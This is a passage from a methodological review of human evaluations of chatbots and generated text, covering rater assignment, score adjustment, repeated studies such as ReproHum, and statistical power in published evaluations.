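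The variance components explain this order. The r effect cancels when each rater judges the same number of translations from every system, and the pr effect also cancels when those translations are of the same documents. For example, a rater who dislikes informal writing will mark down every system's translation of an informal document.

Later translation studies have built on this design. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had the same three people rate all systems' translations of each document. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether raters should see several translations at once. Professional translators judged ten Japanese versions of each English passage, seeing one to four at a time. Showing three at a time cut the average time per translation from 78 to 54 seconds. The average gap between two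 raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

However, the ranking became only slightly more stable. Zouhar and colleagues compared rankings from part of the data with the full ranking, and the average correlation was 0.80 with one translation on the screen and 0.81 with three. Translations also scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside them. Some systems' averages differed by less than that, so it mattered that they chose at random which translations appeared together. A team could use the same layout for short chatbot replies, but three long conversations would be hard to compare side by side.

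#### Sharing the work equally

Riley and colleagues recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work. This made rankings more stable in one of their two datasets (German), but in the other (Chinese), rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the rating.

They attribute this to differences in how the raters disagreed. On average, two Chinese raters' rankings of the systems correlated at 0.29 on a single document but at 0.85 over all the documents they shared. The figures for German were 0.40 and 0.69. Two Chinese raters who each judged many documents would therefore rank the systems in much the same order, while splitting the documents among several raters let disagreements about individual documents affect the ranking more.

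The small pool of raters may also have contributed. The Chinese data had two sets of documents, each with its own three raters. If one randomly chosen rater judges nearly all of each set, two simulated studies will have the same pair of raters one time in nine. Those two studies will agree because they contain nearly the same ratings, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other raters would rank the systems.

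For a claim about people in general, it is safer to have each rater do an equal share of the work. If one of ten raters does half the work and the other nine split the rest evenly, the panel averages out differences in preference only as well as 3.6 raters with equal shares would. Shares can easily become this uneven on crowdsourcing platforms that let people rate as much as they like.

#### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

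Some teams adjust the scores after collecting them. The usual method, Z-scoring, subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. This makes scores comparable between strict and lenient raters, and between raters who use more or less of the scale.

Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend Z-scoring. When the same rater judged every system's translation of a document and all raters had equal shares of the work, Z-scoring made rankings more stable, but often only slightly. It helped more when raters were assigned poorly. For Chinese, it could make up for not giving all of a document's translations to the same rater.

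Like the Rasch correction, Z-scoring doesn't help when each rater judges only one model. If one group gives the new model an average of 4.1 and another gives the old model 3.9, subtracting each rater's average leaves both models with an average of zero.

Adjusting scores for each rater's average can also distort results when raters see different mixtures of systems. A rater who happens to receive several terrible outputs will have a low average, so the other outputs they judged will look better after the adjustment. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) used simulations based on real data from a yearly translation competition and found that an unusually good or bad system could change how the others ranked.

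#### One rating or two

Finally, Riley and colleagues compared one rating per translation with two ratings per translation for half as many documents, keeping the total number of ratings the same. Single ratings gave consistently more stable rankings in both languages, which agrees with the results for summaries.

The raters were professionals who did this work regularly, and Riley and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less experienced people. Still, Steen and Markert found the same advantage with crowdworkers, on a different task and using a different measure. Riley and colleagues also had no more than three ratings of any translation, so they could not test large panels.

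### Changing how ratings are combined

A team that has already collected its ratings can't change who judged what, but it can change how it combines them. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method meant to keep a ranking stable when some of the raters drop out. It assumes that each response has an unseen level of quality, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and works as follows:

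1. Estimate how often each rater gives each label to responses at each level. A strict rater, for example, may call many correct responses only partly correct.
2. Use these estimates and the labels to calculate the probability that a response belongs to each level. Repeat both steps until the estimates settle.
3. Give the response its expected credit. If it has a 60% chance of being correct, worth 1 point, and a 30% chance of being partly correct, worth 0.5, it receives 0.75.
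4. Average the credit over all of a system's responses.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared STABLEVAL with majority vote and with Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that also estimates each rater's errors but then picks the single most likely label. In the example above, Dawid–Skene would give the response full credit.

They tested the methods on four existing datasets by repeatedly removing random raters and ranking the systems again. The last three columns of the table show the average standard deviation of a system's rank, so lower numbers mean more stable rankings.

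| Dataset | Raters | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot replies) | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Only the MT-Bench result favors STABLEVAL. ConvAbuse and QAGS each compare two systems that are far apart, so every method always ranked them the same way. STABLEVAL did slightly worse on MSLR, which has only 78 ratings from two people, probably too few to estimate how each person rates.

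Even on MT-Bench the improvement was modest. In tests with artificial data, STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene produced equally stable rankings, and those from majority vote were only slightly less stable. Bonagiri and colleagues did not compare STABLEVAL with the plain average of the ratings, which most chatbot evaluations use. STABLEVAL may have less of an advantage over an average than over majority vote, because an average does not discard disagreement.

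The method also assumes that a rater makes the same kinds of errors whichever system wrote the response, so it lacks an mr term, as does the basic Rasch equation. Because it judges raters by how closely their ratings match the estimated quality levels, it may give less weight to people with unusual but sincere preferences. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that it could obscure minority views. It is therefore better suited to judging correctness, where some raters may be careless or mistaken, than to finding out which chatbot people prefer.

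### When an item needs ten or more ratings

The advice to rate each output once is for comparing average scores, which takes many items and many raters overall. Korn and Welty say that evaluations often need more than ten raters per item, but their recommendation is for describing how opinion divides on a particular item.

Suppose 50 people each rate both models on ten prompts, which gives 500 ratings per model. If every rater has different prompts, the study covers 500 prompts, and with the invented components it can detect a difference as small as 0.17. If ten people rate each prompt, the study covers only 50 prompts and can detect a difference as small as 0.28. Each reply's score is much less certain in the first design, but those errors largely cancel when the team averages over 500 replies.

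The first design can't show whether people disagree about a particular reply, because each reply has only one rating. Even ten ratings per reply give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree. If six out of ten raters call a reply safe, the 95% interval for the share of people who would agree runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%.

One rating per reply can't show how much opinions of that reply vary, however many replies are rated. This is why many ratings per item often worked better in the N and K simulations for metrics that compare the full spread of ratings.

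The best number of ratings per conversation also depends on whether a team judges precision by p-value or by the width of the confidence interval. For total variation on DICES-350, with a budget of 500 ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that 80 ratings per conversation gave the smallest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise concludes that the right allocation depends on the goal. It cites Dorner and Hardt's theoretical result that, for certain comparisons with two possible outcomes, labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones if the budget is large enough.

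Some evidence from conversations supports the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets in which several people had labeled the emotions in conversations. It tested whether a fixed number of labels predicted the panels' judgments better when spread over many items or concentrated on a few. Spreading them gave better predictions in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. Extra labels for the same item still helped, but the first extra label improved predictions about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second.

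A team that wants both a precise comparison and some idea of how raters' opinions differ can divide its ratings between the two. In the example with 50 raters, the team could collect one rating per model on each of 400 prompts, then use the remaining 100 ratings per model to have ten people judge each of ten other prompts. Even if the team left those ten prompts out of the comparison, the smallest detectable difference would rise only from 0.17 to 0.18.

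## Experiments that compare or repeat dialogue evaluations

Researchers have also run experiments on chatbot conversations themselves. Some compare ways of collecting ratings, and others repeat a whole study with new raters and new conversations.

Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2022 and tested chatbots far weaker than today's. They are useful evidence about measurement methods, but the gaps in quality between the chatbots were often large and obvious. Some chatbots regularly gave nonsensical replies, and a method that exposes nonsense quickly may be no better than others at distinguishing two fluent models.

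In *HEART* (2026), sixteen newer language models and a group of people each continued the same 300 emotional conversations, and raters chose between pairs of replies. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (another agreement statistic, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.673. Because every model continued the same conversations, no model could benefit from getting easier ones. But the design doesn't test how a model's own earlier replies affect a conversation, or whether another way of collecting ratings would produce the same ranking.

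### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues applied five methods to the same four chatbots. In one task, which provided two of the methods, crowdworkers chatted with a single chatbot, judged each reply and scored the whole conversation at the end. In another, they chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn. For the last two methods, other workers read two finished conversations and chose between the chatbots in them. One method used chats with people, and the other used "self-chats", in which a chatbot talked to itself. Each worker could contribute only one conversation per chatbot, or one for each combination of chatbot pair and question, so that no one person's taste could dominate the results.

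Smith and colleagues compared four closely related chatbots. The full version had 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length. The others were a version without the minimum, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without fine-tuning (extra training) on conversations. The table shows how often the full version won when workers were asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation.

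| Method | Average number of ratings | Worker-hours | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller version | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at each turn | 231 | 5.7 | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between chats with people | 324 | 6.0 | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between self-chats | As above | As above | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply of one chatbot | 411 | 4.4 | 55% | 59% | 64% |
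| Score one chatbot at the end | 68 | Same 4.4 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the two methods in which workers rated one chatbot, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of both chatbots at random and counted how often the full version did better. The hours for these methods are per chatbot and cover all three questions in the study (preference, humanness and interestingness), while the hours for the other methods are per pair and per question. Asking all three questions about one pair would take about 9 hours if workers rated each chatbot separately and 17 or 18 if they chose between the two.

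No method was best for every pair of chatbots. Choosing between replies at each turn worked best for comparing the fine-tuned chatbot with the version without fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suggest that a senseless reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading two finished ones. The gap between methods was even larger for humanness, at 93% for choices at each turn and 54% for choices between chats with people. When the chatbots differed in reply length, every method that showed them side by side gave a clear winner, while single ratings barely separated them. All the methods struggled to separate the smaller version from the full one, though scores at the end of the conversation did slightly better than the rest.

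The 93% is partly due to how Smith and colleagues counted. It is the share of conversations in which the full version won more turns than its rival. The full version won 82% of individual turns. If workers' choices at five turns were independent, a chatbot with an 82% chance of winning each turn would win most turns in about 96% of conversations. Counting by conversation therefore makes the same preference look stronger. The 70% for whole conversations is a share of single choices, so it is fairer to compare it with the 82%. Choosing at each turn still shows a stronger preference, but the gap is 12 percentage points rather than 23.

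Smith and colleagues also left out the chatbots' first replies because this separated the chatbots better. They chose this rule using the same data, so the method may look somewhat more sensitive than it would be in a new study. Workers preferred the smaller version's first reply 74% of the time, apparently because the full version rarely began with "Hi" or "Hello". A study that tested only first replies would have ranked these two chatbots in the opposite order.

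A higher win rate is not necessarily more accurate, because a method that encourages workers to favor long replies would also produce one. Smith and colleagues treated a higher win rate as a sign of a sensitive method because they expected the full version to be best.

Smith and colleagues also estimated how much worker time each method needs to reach a significant result, and found roughly the same pattern. These estimates are probably too low for the methods that use choices, because the tests treated every choice as independent, even though choices at different turns come from one person in one conversation. Choices between finished conversations also reuse the same conversations, since 18 with each chatbot can form 324 pairs. If one chatbot's 18 conversations happened to go well, all 324 choices would favor it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set of conversations may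 not represent a chatbot's performance.

### Scores that shift from day to day

As noted in the opening section, the ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites a similar 2021 finding that running the same evaluation on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a crowdsourcing platform) on different days of the week could change the result.

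The day of rating is therefore another facet. Suppose any chatbot's average score varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If a team rates its old model on Monday and its new one on Tuesday, and the two are equally good, the gap between their scores will have a standard deviation of 0.14 from day-to-day variation alone. A gap of 0.2 or more in either direction would appear about 16% of the time, and hiring more raters on the same two days would not reduce that risk.

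Rating both models on both days removes any shift in ratings between the days, provided it affects both models equally. This is why Smith and colleagues ran all four chatbots at once when collecting single ratings. This design doesn't help if Monday's workers like long replies more than Tuesday's do, because the shift then favors the model that writes longer replies. Spreading the work over more days averages out such differences, as Smith and colleagues did by collecting their paired comparisons over several weeks.

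Smith and colleagues also measured how much win rates varied over time. They divided the ratings, in order, into blocks of 45 minutes of worker time and calculated the standard deviation of the win rate across blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for choices between self-chats, 8 to 11 for choices at each turn, 12 to 14 for ratings of each reply, and 14 to 16 for scores at the end of a conversation. They consider the variation in end-of-conversation scores a reason to avoid them.

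However, most of this variation probably comes from chance rather than the day. Going by the averages in the table, a block contains about 40 choices between conversations, and chance alone would make win rates from such blocks vary by 6 to 8 points. A block contains only about 12 end-of-conversation scores, so chance would make the win rates from those scores vary more. Smith and colleagues give much the same explanation. The analysis shows how precise a result each method gives for 45 minutes of work, but it can't separate changes in the crowd from sampling error.

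Who the raters are can have a similar effect. According to Ji, Graham and colleagues, Amazon employees in the first Alexa Prize chatbot contest gave average ratings 20% lower than the public's, but the two groups' overall scores correlated at 0.93. Using only employees as raters would have made the chatbots' scores much lower but changed their ranking little.

### Agreement, sensitivity and cost

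*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested evaluation methods on longer conversations. Forty-six students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, and each about 30 messages long. Experienced annotators from a pool of 125 then judged the conversations in four ways. They rated each reply on eight qualities, rated whole conversations on the same qualities, or chose between two conversations. In the fourth method, called ABC-Eval, they answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it ignored the user or contradicted the chatbot's earlier statements.

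To measure agreement, Finch and colleagues had a different person judge 100 of the conversations a second time. Readers agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on most ratings or choices. Clear definitions probably helped, and training may have as well. Before using the labels, readers practiced on three conversations with prepared answers and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third. Agreement was similar for ratings and choices, except that readers agreed more on which of two conversations was better overall than on how good a single conversation was.

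Finch and colleagues measured sensitivity by counting how many of the six pairs of chatbots each question separated at the 5% level. They used only 32 conversations per chatbot, to match the number of paired comparisons available. The table averages their counts over all the questions in each method.

| Method | Pairs separated, out of six | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels (ABC-Eval) | 3.3 | 15.2 |
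| Ratings of each reply | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Ratings of whole conversations | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Choices between conversations | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The time for ABC-Eval is for the shorter set of labels that Finch and colleagues kept after testing all 16.

These counts depend partly on what each method measured. The yes-or-no labels cover different things, and chatbots may differ more in how often they get facts wrong than in overall quality. The label for false facts separated all six pairs, while the one for insulting or hateful replies separated none, because the chatbots hardly ever gave such replies. Overall quality is a fairer test because three of the methods measured it. Ratings of each reply separated four pairs, while choices and ratings of whole conversations separated one each.

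Even this comparison may favor the methods that judge every reply. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 replies from a chatbot, and a test that treats them as independent will find too many significant differences. The tests of the yes-or-no labels compared shares of replies, so they appear to have this problem. The paired choices, in contrast, could miss real differences, because with 32 comparisons and no ties a chatbot has to win at least 23, or 72%, for the result to be significant. Few of the preferences Smith and colleagues measured between conversations were that strong.

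Comparing equal numbers of conversations also ignores how long each method takes. In the time it takes to label 32 conversations with ABC-Eval, readers could rate about 170 whole conversations. If the team already has the conversations, rating 170 instead of 32 would lower the smallest detectable difference from about 0.7 to 0.3 standard deviations of a single rating. Finch and colleagues say that rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding ABC-Eval to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

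They calculate that ratings of whole conversations, using all 100 per chatbot, could detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations 80% of the time. They assume a standard deviation of 1 point, so this is 0.4 points on the five-point scale, twice the gap between 4.1 and 3.9. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 400 conversations per chatbot.

The calculation treats the 100 conversations as independent, although the same people took part in many of them. A student could hold up to 18 conversations, and a reader could judge up to 60 for each task, so seven readers could have covered all 400. With the invented variance components from earlier, a panel of seven could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 0.26, however many conversations they read. The 125 available readers could detect much smaller gaps, but only if they shared the work.

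#### Changing the raters or the scale

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports a later experiment in which four groups of evaluators judged four chatbots. Changing the group made only minor differences to rating-scale results but affected paired choices more. However, evaluators with different levels of chatbot experience gave noticeably different ratings.

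This result seems to conflict with the usual argument for paired choices, which is that they avoid the problem of some raters being stricter than others. But differences in strictness also cancel out of ratings when everyone in a group rates all the chatbots, and neither method removes differences in which chatbot people prefer. Choices may give noisier results when there are few of them, as in the 2022 experiment.

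The rating scale can also affect how much raters agree. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, gave four groups of 40 crowdworkers the same replies to 50 Reddit conversations. One group scored coherence from 1 to 6. Another gave each reply any number from 0 to 999, knowing that a reply written by a person counted as 100. On a reliability coefficient where 1 is perfect, the first group reached 0.77 and the second 0.92. Ranking the replies gave 0.80.

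These coefficients probably describe the average of all 40 raters' scores, because they fell when Santhanam and Shaikh analyzed fewer raters. A coefficient of 0.92 for 40 raters implies about 0.22 for one. The fixed reference point may also have raised agreement without making the ratings more informative. Scores for coherence and readability correlated at 0.79 with the reference point, compared with 0.1 on the six-point scale, so raters may have been giving both qualities the same general score.

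### Repeating an evaluation of ten chatbots

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran the same live evaluation twice in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They tested ten chatbots, made from five models, each with and without a "persona" (a few sentences describing a character for the chatbot to play). About 250 crowdworkers took part in each run. In each task, a worker talked to five of the ten chatbots and to a sixth that the researchers had deliberately broken, in random order and without knowing which was which. Workers chose their own topics, wrote at least ten messages to each chatbot, and then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

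Ji and colleagues excluded workers who did not rate the broken chatbot clearly below the others. This left about 100 to 115 conversations per chatbot in the first run and 75 to 95 in the second. They converted the remaining workers' scores to z-scores. The table shows the overall scores.

| Model | No persona, run 1 | No persona, run 2 | Persona, run 1 | Persona, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
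| Poly-encoder | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Memory network | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| LSTM | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The standardized scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969, and the raw scores at 0.959. Across the seven statements, the correlation ranged from 0.65 for how robotic the chatbot seemed to 0.96 for how fluent it was. Ji and colleagues also ran a version in which they assigned the topics, and its scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run.

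Yet when each pair of chatbots was tested for a significant difference at the 5% level, the conclusion was the same in both runs for only 82% of pairs. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs, so about eight pairs differed significantly in one run but not in the other.

Both results are possible because the chatbots differed so much. The first three models in the table all scored well above the last two, and 24 of the 45 pairs compare a chatbot from the higher group with one from the lower group. Almost any study would rank those pairs correctly, and they are the main reason the correlation is high. Among the six better chatbots alone, the correlation between runs falls to about 0.82. The three worst chatbots in the first run finished in the reverse order in the second.

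The repeat also gives a direct estimate of the method's precision. The changes in the chatbots' scores between the two runs had a standard deviation of about 0.07. The gap between two chatbots within one run should have a standard error of about the same size, because it is also a difference between two uncertain averages. The smallest detectable difference is then about 0.2, and 15 of the 45 pairs of chatbots were closer together than that in the first run.

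Repeated runs often disagree on whether the gap is significant for pairs near this limit. If the true gap is 0.14, each run has about an even chance of finding it significant, so two runs agree only half the time. At 0.2, they agree 68% of the time. They agree nearly always when the gap is very large, and about 90% of the time when there is no gap.

The comparisons that matter to a developer are often between models with similar scores. For example, adding a persona lowered the bi-encoder's score by 0.22 in the first run but by only 0.03 in the second. A developer who saw only one run might have concluded that the persona did real harm or that it made no difference. The results are more consistent when all five models are considered together, with the version without a persona scoring higher in nine of the ten comparisons across both runs.

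Ji and colleagues kept the platform, instructions and rules for excluding workers the same, so the correlation of 0.969 measures how consistent the results were with newly recruited workers and new conversations. It doesn't show what would happen if another team ran the study or recruited different kinds of people.

#### What screening does to the panel

Both runs included a broken chatbot that chose its replies at random from old conversations and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere, so anyone paying attention should have noticed. To pass the test, a worker had to rate the ordinary chatbots significantly higher than the broken one. In the first run, 69.5% of the workers passed, and in the second, 56.0% did.

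Most of the removed ratings were probably noise. Pairs of workers who failed hardly agreed with each other, while the correlation between pairs who passed was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Workers who failed also wrote less, with a median of 48 words per conversation, compared with 63 for those who passed.

Some of the workers who failed the screening may have been careful. On average, they spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed. The ordinary chatbots averaged only about 29 to 52 out of 100, and a demanding worker might reasonably have rated them all close to zero and failed. A worker who enjoyed every conversation, even the nonsensical one, would have failed too. The screening removes these people along with those who clicked at random, so agreement rises partly because the remaining workers all rated the nonsensical conversation lower than the ordinary ones.

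The results therefore describe crowdworkers who clearly prefer an ordinary chatbot to a nonsensical one. That population is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't include all crowdworkers, let alone all users. The gap between the two runs' pass rates is about three times its standard error, so the runs also drew on noticeably different crowds. Without the screening, they might have agreed less.

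A team can show how much its screening matters by also reporting the results for everyone who took part. It should set the screening rule in advance, since otherwise it could try several and keep the one that favors its new model. With today's chatbots, the same test would probably exclude fewer raters who have high standards, because ordinary replies are now much better than nonsense. Passing it would show that a rater was paying attention, but not that they could judge small differences in quality.

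### Repeating evaluations in other laboratories

In the ReproHum project, laboratories around the world repeated published human evaluations of computer-generated text. Each repeat covered one question from the original study, such as which paraphrase best kept the meaning of a sentence. The organizers obtained detailed information from the original researchers and planned for two laboratories to repeat each experiment without discussing it with each other. The texts were mostly summaries, paraphrases, definitions and other short outputs, so the results are less direct evidence about conversations than those of Ji and colleagues. However, the ReproHum repeats changed the laboratory as well as the raters.

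*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) together report the outcomes of 22 repeats by the project's partner laboratories. In 11 of these, every pair of systems came out in the same order as in the original study. Of 154 pairs in total, 116 (about 75%) kept their order, compared with roughly half expected by chance. Some of the original differences were tiny, so a reversed pair doesn't always contradict a claim in the original study.

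The table shows the seven experiments in these overviews that two laboratories had completed.

| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Pairs in the same order, lab 1 | Pairs in the same order, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of paraphrases (2021 study) | 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of paraphrases (2022 study) | 180 and 180 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
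| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 and 4 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 and 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of controlled text | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall quality of extracted summaries | 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Two careful repeats of the fact-checking experiment produced different results. In each study, three raters ranked a reference explanation and two automatic ones for each of 40 claims. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, found the same order as the original study, with the reference explanations best. In the other laboratory, the reference explanations came last. With so few raters, differences in what people look for in an explanation could account for the disagreement. The laboratories may also have carried out the instructions differently.

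A large panel does not guarantee the same result either. The experiment on controlled text had at least 90 raters in each repeat, but only half of its findings held. In the original study, the most common answer for two of the four pairs was that the texts were equally fluent. Raters in both repeats chose that answer less often, so one text won in each of those pairs. The raters may have understood the option differently, which hiring more of them would not have fixed.

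Scores often changed a lot between the original study and its repeats, even when the systems' ranking stayed the same. For the scientific definitions, the best system's average fell from 3.71 on a four-point scale to 3.12 in one repeat and 3.02 in the other. The second-best fell from 3.20 to 2.57 and 2.40. Each study had only two raters, so a strict pair would lower every score. In one repeat of the meeting summaries, nearly every system scored much lower, yet the scores correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. Researchers who compared a new system's score with the published scores could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

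Using the same materials doesn't remove all discrepancies either. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes another ReproHum repeat, of an evaluation of a tool that finds translation errors. The repeat supported the original study's main claims, but some results differed even though it used the same data, interface and guidelines.

When studies disagreed, Belz and colleagues asked language models to rate the same texts as a "sanity check". In one case, two people had checked scientific definitions from three systems for factual errors. Counting a definition as wrong if either person found an error, the error rates were 38%, 52% and 86% in the original study, but 78% for all three systems in the repeat. The language models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. Belz and colleagues therefore think the original result is probably closer to the truth, and add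 that the repeat may have had unusual raters. The language models' ranking is reasonable evidence about factual errors, which someone can look up. It would be much weaker evidence about which chatbot people prefer, because language models can all give high ratings to qualities that most people don't value.

Belz and colleagues also looked for what the most repeatable experiments had in common. Their main measure, the coefficient of variation, is how much a system's scores vary between studies, as a percentage of their average. They call values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. Among experiments from 2023 to 2025 with at least seven raters, all but one had a value below 23. Experiments also tended to repeat better when raters compared systems instead of scoring them separately, and when there were only two or three possible answers. Experiments with tasks that required more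 thought, such as counting errors, tended to repeat worse.

These patterns come from a small and varied set of studies, so they can't show that adding raters caused the improvement. Researchers often use large crowds for simple questions and a few experts for difficult ones, and the simple questions might have repeated well with small panels too. One set of experiments used only three raters per study and still had coefficients between 3 and 10. The coefficient also measures changes in the scores themselves, so a repeat with a stricter panel can look like a failure even if it ranks the systems in the same order.

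## How published panel evaluations of chatbots measure up

Readers of a chatbot evaluation can rarely wait for another laboratory to repeat it, so they have to judge its precision from the published description. That description often omits the number of raters, which responses each person rated, or how uncertain the result is.

### What papers report about their raters

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of computer-generated text, most often dialogue. The number of items judged was reported in 85% of the papers and the number of raters in 77%, but only 46% gave a figure for agreement between raters. Just 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power analysis to choose the size of the study. Mei and colleagues counted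 a detail as reported even if it was incomplete, so full reporting is probably rarer. On yes-or-no questions, their coders' agreement with the lead authors had a kappa of only about 0.5, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Among the papers that gave numbers, the median was three raters and 170 items. If three raters each judge two models' replies to the same 170 prompts, the invented variance components from earlier give a smallest detectable difference of 0.43, more than twice the gap between 4.1 and 3.9. Raters' differing preferences between the models cause 84% of the error variance, so doubling the number of prompts would lower the smallest detectable difference only to 0.41. In practice, both figures would be higher with so few raters.

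Many papers are also vague about who the raters were. Of those that described their raters, half used experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors, who may recognize their own system's output.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period, using a language model to extract details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model agreed with the correct answers about as well as two people agreed with each other. The papers reported how people were recruited for about 90% of their 2,667 rating and labeling tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and made the instructions available for 34%. Throughout the period, papers gave fewer details about people evaluating models than about people building datasets, even though the evaluations often supported the paper's main claim. Reporting improved until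 2021 and more slowly after that. A checklist that the main conferences introduced in 2022 produced no substantial jump.

### What the usual study can detect

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, each between a new system and the best earlier one on a rating scale. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 items or fewer, and 57% used three ratings per item. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments or the total number of raters for 28%.

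Card and colleagues then estimated how much raters and items vary in several large datasets and simulated new studies with the same amount of variation. With high variation, which most of the datasets had, a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power (at least 80%) only if the true difference was 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with low variation, the usual designs were too small to detect a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 points on the five-point scale, which would take ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

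Card and colleagues conclude that studies should use more raters per item, while in the experiments on summaries and translations, one rating per item worked best. These results may not conflict, because every rater in Card and colleagues' simulation judged every item. Going from three ratings per item to ten therefore also meant going from three people to ten, and the larger panel could account for all of the improvement.

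Howcroft and Rieser point out that these simulations calculated p-values without allowing for the small number of raters, so they probably make small panels look better than they are. In the evaluations Howcroft and Rieser reanalyzed, nine of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of a step on a six-point scale. A study with 100 items and three ratings per item would usually need an ordinal analysis to detect even a three-quarter-step difference 80% of the time. Most studies use a linear analysis instead, and only about a third report any significance test, according to surveys from 2018 and 2019.

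Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. In the earlier example, where five raters judge two models on 120 prompts, an observed gap must be at least 0.25 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.2, about a third of such studies will reach that threshold, and the gaps they observe will average 0.34. If teams publish only their significant results, readers will therefore think the improvement is about 70% larger than it is.

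The problem may grow as models improve. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that good models' outputs may differ less often or more subtly, so telling the models apart takes more judgments.

### Six evaluations with recruited raters

Some recent chatbot evaluations are far larger than the median study, while others have just as few raters. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) analyzes data in which paid raters compared Llama 2 and an early ChatGPT, the oldest models in the six examples below. Two evaluations tested Google's models as tutors. In *LearnLM* (2024), teaching experts read pairs of tutoring conversations. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators played students in live chats with two models, and a second group of experts then read the conversations.

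Of the other three evaluations, one covers general use and two cover mental health. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) asked members of the public to compare 28 models. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) had experts with psychiatric training rate replies from nine models and a human. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) had counseling experts rate Japanese-language sessions between chatbot counselors and a simulated client.

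| Evaluation | Raters | What they judged | Ratings of each item | Did the same rater judge both models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* | 2,104 paid raters | 13,372 conversations, most with a single turn | At least 3 | Yes |
| *LearnLM* | 228 teaching experts | Pairs of conversations held by the same person | 3 (target) | Yes |
| *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, live chats | 189 educators | 1,333 pairs of conversations | 1 | Yes |
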